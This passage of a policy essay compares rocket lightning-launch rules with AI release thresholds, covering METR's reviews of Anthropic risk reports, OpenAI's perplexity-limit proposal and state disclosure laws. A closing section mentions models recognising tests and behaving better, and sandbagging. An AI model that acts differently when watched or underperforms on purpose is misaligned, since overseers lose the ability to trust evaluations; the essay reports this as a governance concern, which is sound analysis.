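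| Feature | Lightning rules | AI release thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Set before the decision | Yes, including the exceptions | Yes, but the developer can rewrite them between releases |
| Measurable hazard | The electric field, or a radar echo that researchers have compared with it | Scores on tests of ability, from which the developer infers the danger |
| Outside experts | A panel recommends changes, and several agencies must agree | Reviewers comment, and the developer decides |
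| Written rationale | Published for each rule, including its weak points | Announcements and risk reports, in varying detail |
| Burden of proof | "Clear and convincing evidence" from whoever wants a looser rule | No common standard |

The frameworks come closest to the lightning rules on the first point. OpenAI wrote down even its exception about rivals in advance, which is better than inventing one in the week of a release. But that exception depends on what another company has done. When a Soyuz survived a lightning strike in 2019, Cape Canaveral did not take that as a reason to launch into storms. OpenAI can argue, as a launch director cannot, that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one more model with the same ability may add little harm. A second rocket in a thunderstorm is in as much danger as the first.

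The written reasons have improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument into numbered claims and gives many of them a rough likelihood. For example, it says the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It has separate sections on the company's updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and it lists ways the argument could be wrong. This resembles the panel's *Rationales*, which admitted that nobody had specific evidence for the 15-minute wait after a high field reading.

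The biggest difference is the burden of proof for relaxing a rule. Researchers flew through 29 anvil clouds before the panel let rockets do the same, and NASA and the Air Force then had to approve the new limit. Anthropic could drop its promise to stop even if others didn't, based on an argument that it judged sufficient itself.

### What an outside reviewer can see

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its arguments. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed.

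In October, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training.

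The reviewers had access to the internal report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could also judge whether the report's argument held together, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers could not find what Anthropic's own tests had missed. A reviewer who has only the developer's report is like a weather officer who has only the launch company's summary of the radar data. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods in the report would have detected a higher risk. At Cape Canaveral, a team that thought a cloud was probably safe but did not trust its instruments to detect danger would have to hold the countdown. The reviewers' main reason for feeling reassured will also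 weaken as models become more capable.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed. Their openness about these terms makes this review more credible, but if a developer vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

METR had much more access for a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again covered automated research and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build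 and its overall rate of progress, and said that its current models alone had not shown that the threshold was met.

Greater access probably helped METR reach the sharper finding, although the two autumn reviews addressed different questions. It also made the conclusion harder for anyone else to check. In a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. By contrast, the panel could publish its cloud measurements without increasing the danger from lightning.

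### Perplexity as a stand-in for danger

Nobody can measure the electric field inside a cloud on launch day, so the team uses radar. AI developers have the same difficulty measuring a model's dangerous abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a stand-in, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

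A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both numbers.

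OpenAI published figures for its own models for the first time, showing a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity cannot be below 1, so they must be losses. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not say where the first limit should be. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

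Perplexity has some of the appeal of radar reflectivity. It is a single number, it is available before anyone designs a test for a particular danger, and it is related to the cause of the hazard. Ice charges a cloud and also reflects radio waves. Similarly, learning to predict text gives a model much of its general ability and lowers its perplexity.

Anthropic answered within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it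 would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity set in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

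Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the size of this gap. He used models whose developers let anyone download them, and asked how fast capability rises among models with equal perplexity. It rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that now takes one year would take about

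1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years.

Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly. A real cap would make developers put more effort into everything it didn't cover, so the actual slowdown could be smaller.

A different kind of problem is that companies could game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find, and some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time, would be hard to classify. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare without a common test.

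Radar had flaws too, and the panel replaced its first radar measure with a simpler one. But the panel could test each measure against the electric field that an aircraft had recorded in the same cloud. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of danger to test perplexity against. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The first limit would therefore be a guess, like the 6,000-foot limit on cloud layers in 1970.

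A guess can still be useful, and NASA was right to adopt its four rules before it had better numbers. Larsen and colleagues take much the same view of perplexity. They support Pachocki's proposal as a first standard that people could amend, provided that a reasonable third party oversees it, but they point out that Pachocki names nobody to judge compliance. They also expect developers to build up unused improvements in training methods while any cap is in place, which could produce a sudden jump if someone lifted or broke it. They would prefer to limit those improvements as well.

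### What state laws require when a framework changes

Two American states have made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and to republish it after a material change.

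These laws make it harder to loosen a rule quietly, as the Shuttle's managers did when they dropped the triboelectrification rule from their list. But a developer can make a change without a regulator's permission, and its justification does not have to meet any particular standard of evidence. By contrast, a launch company that wants to use its own lightning criteria must convince the FAA before it flies.

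Some changes may also fall outside the legal duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California's law and European rules. That document is based on the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI might be able to relax one of those practices without California's law requiring an explanation.

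### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike clouds, AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Cloud researchers could fly their aircraft in fair weather, when they knew roughly what the electric field should be, and use the readings to correct for some of the distortion the aircraft caused. Larsen and colleagues suggest a partial equivalent, in which auditors train a model further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. This would help, but auditors have no case like fair weather, in which they already know roughly what the right answer is.

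Developers also react to measurement, and AI release rules could easily copy the lightning rules' ban on switching off inconvenient field mills. A developer that relies on a test to justify a release could be required to report every run of that test, including the ones that went badly.

The physics of lightning also stays the same from year to year. The panel could use measurements from 2000 and 2001 to choose a radar limit in 2014 because Florida's anvil clouds had not changed. AI models change within months, and a new training method can make an old test useless. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds that had been largely hypothetical in 2023.

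AI developers can collect some kinds of evidence much faster than launch operators can. Cape Canaveral would need about 30,000 launches without a strike to confirm that it meets its safety target, whereas a developer could run 30,000 tests of one model before releasing it. These tests would provide little evidence if they were near copies of one another, or if the model could tell them apart from real use.

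The costs of waiting are less alike. A scrub usually costs a day or two, and the weather clears by itself. A model that has crossed a threshold stays dangerous until someone builds better safeguards, which may take months while rivals continue. Waiting is worthwhile if

p > C/L,

where *p* is the chance that waiting prevents the harm, *C* the cost of the delay and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a delay costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion. Waiting then makes sense if *p* is above 0.1 percent. But if the developer would bear only a hundredth of the harm, its own break-even point is 10 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone. NASA and the Air Force had less of a conflict because they owned many of the rockets and satellites at risk.

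Waiting would hurt a company less if the limits applied to everyone, since it would not lose its place to a rival. This is the best argument for the kind of agreement that Pachocki, Altman and Brockman proposed. Nearly all rockets at the Cape must already meet the same lightning criteria.

Finally, the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67 cost money but killed no one, so NASA could absorb the loss and learn from it. Nobody should plan to learn from accidents when the accidents could be the worst harms that AI developers describe. Thresholds for those harms need wide margins before there is any record of accidents, and the case for requiring measurements before loosening the thresholds is stronger than it was for rockets.

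Many AI failures are still small enough to learn from. The breach of Hugging Face may turn out to be like the lightning strikes on Apollo 12, which did little lasting damage and led to new rules within months. A rocket, like an AI model, can endanger people other than its owner, so the launch range enforces the lightning rules rather than the launch company. An AI developer currently both releases its own models and enforces the thresholds for releasing them.
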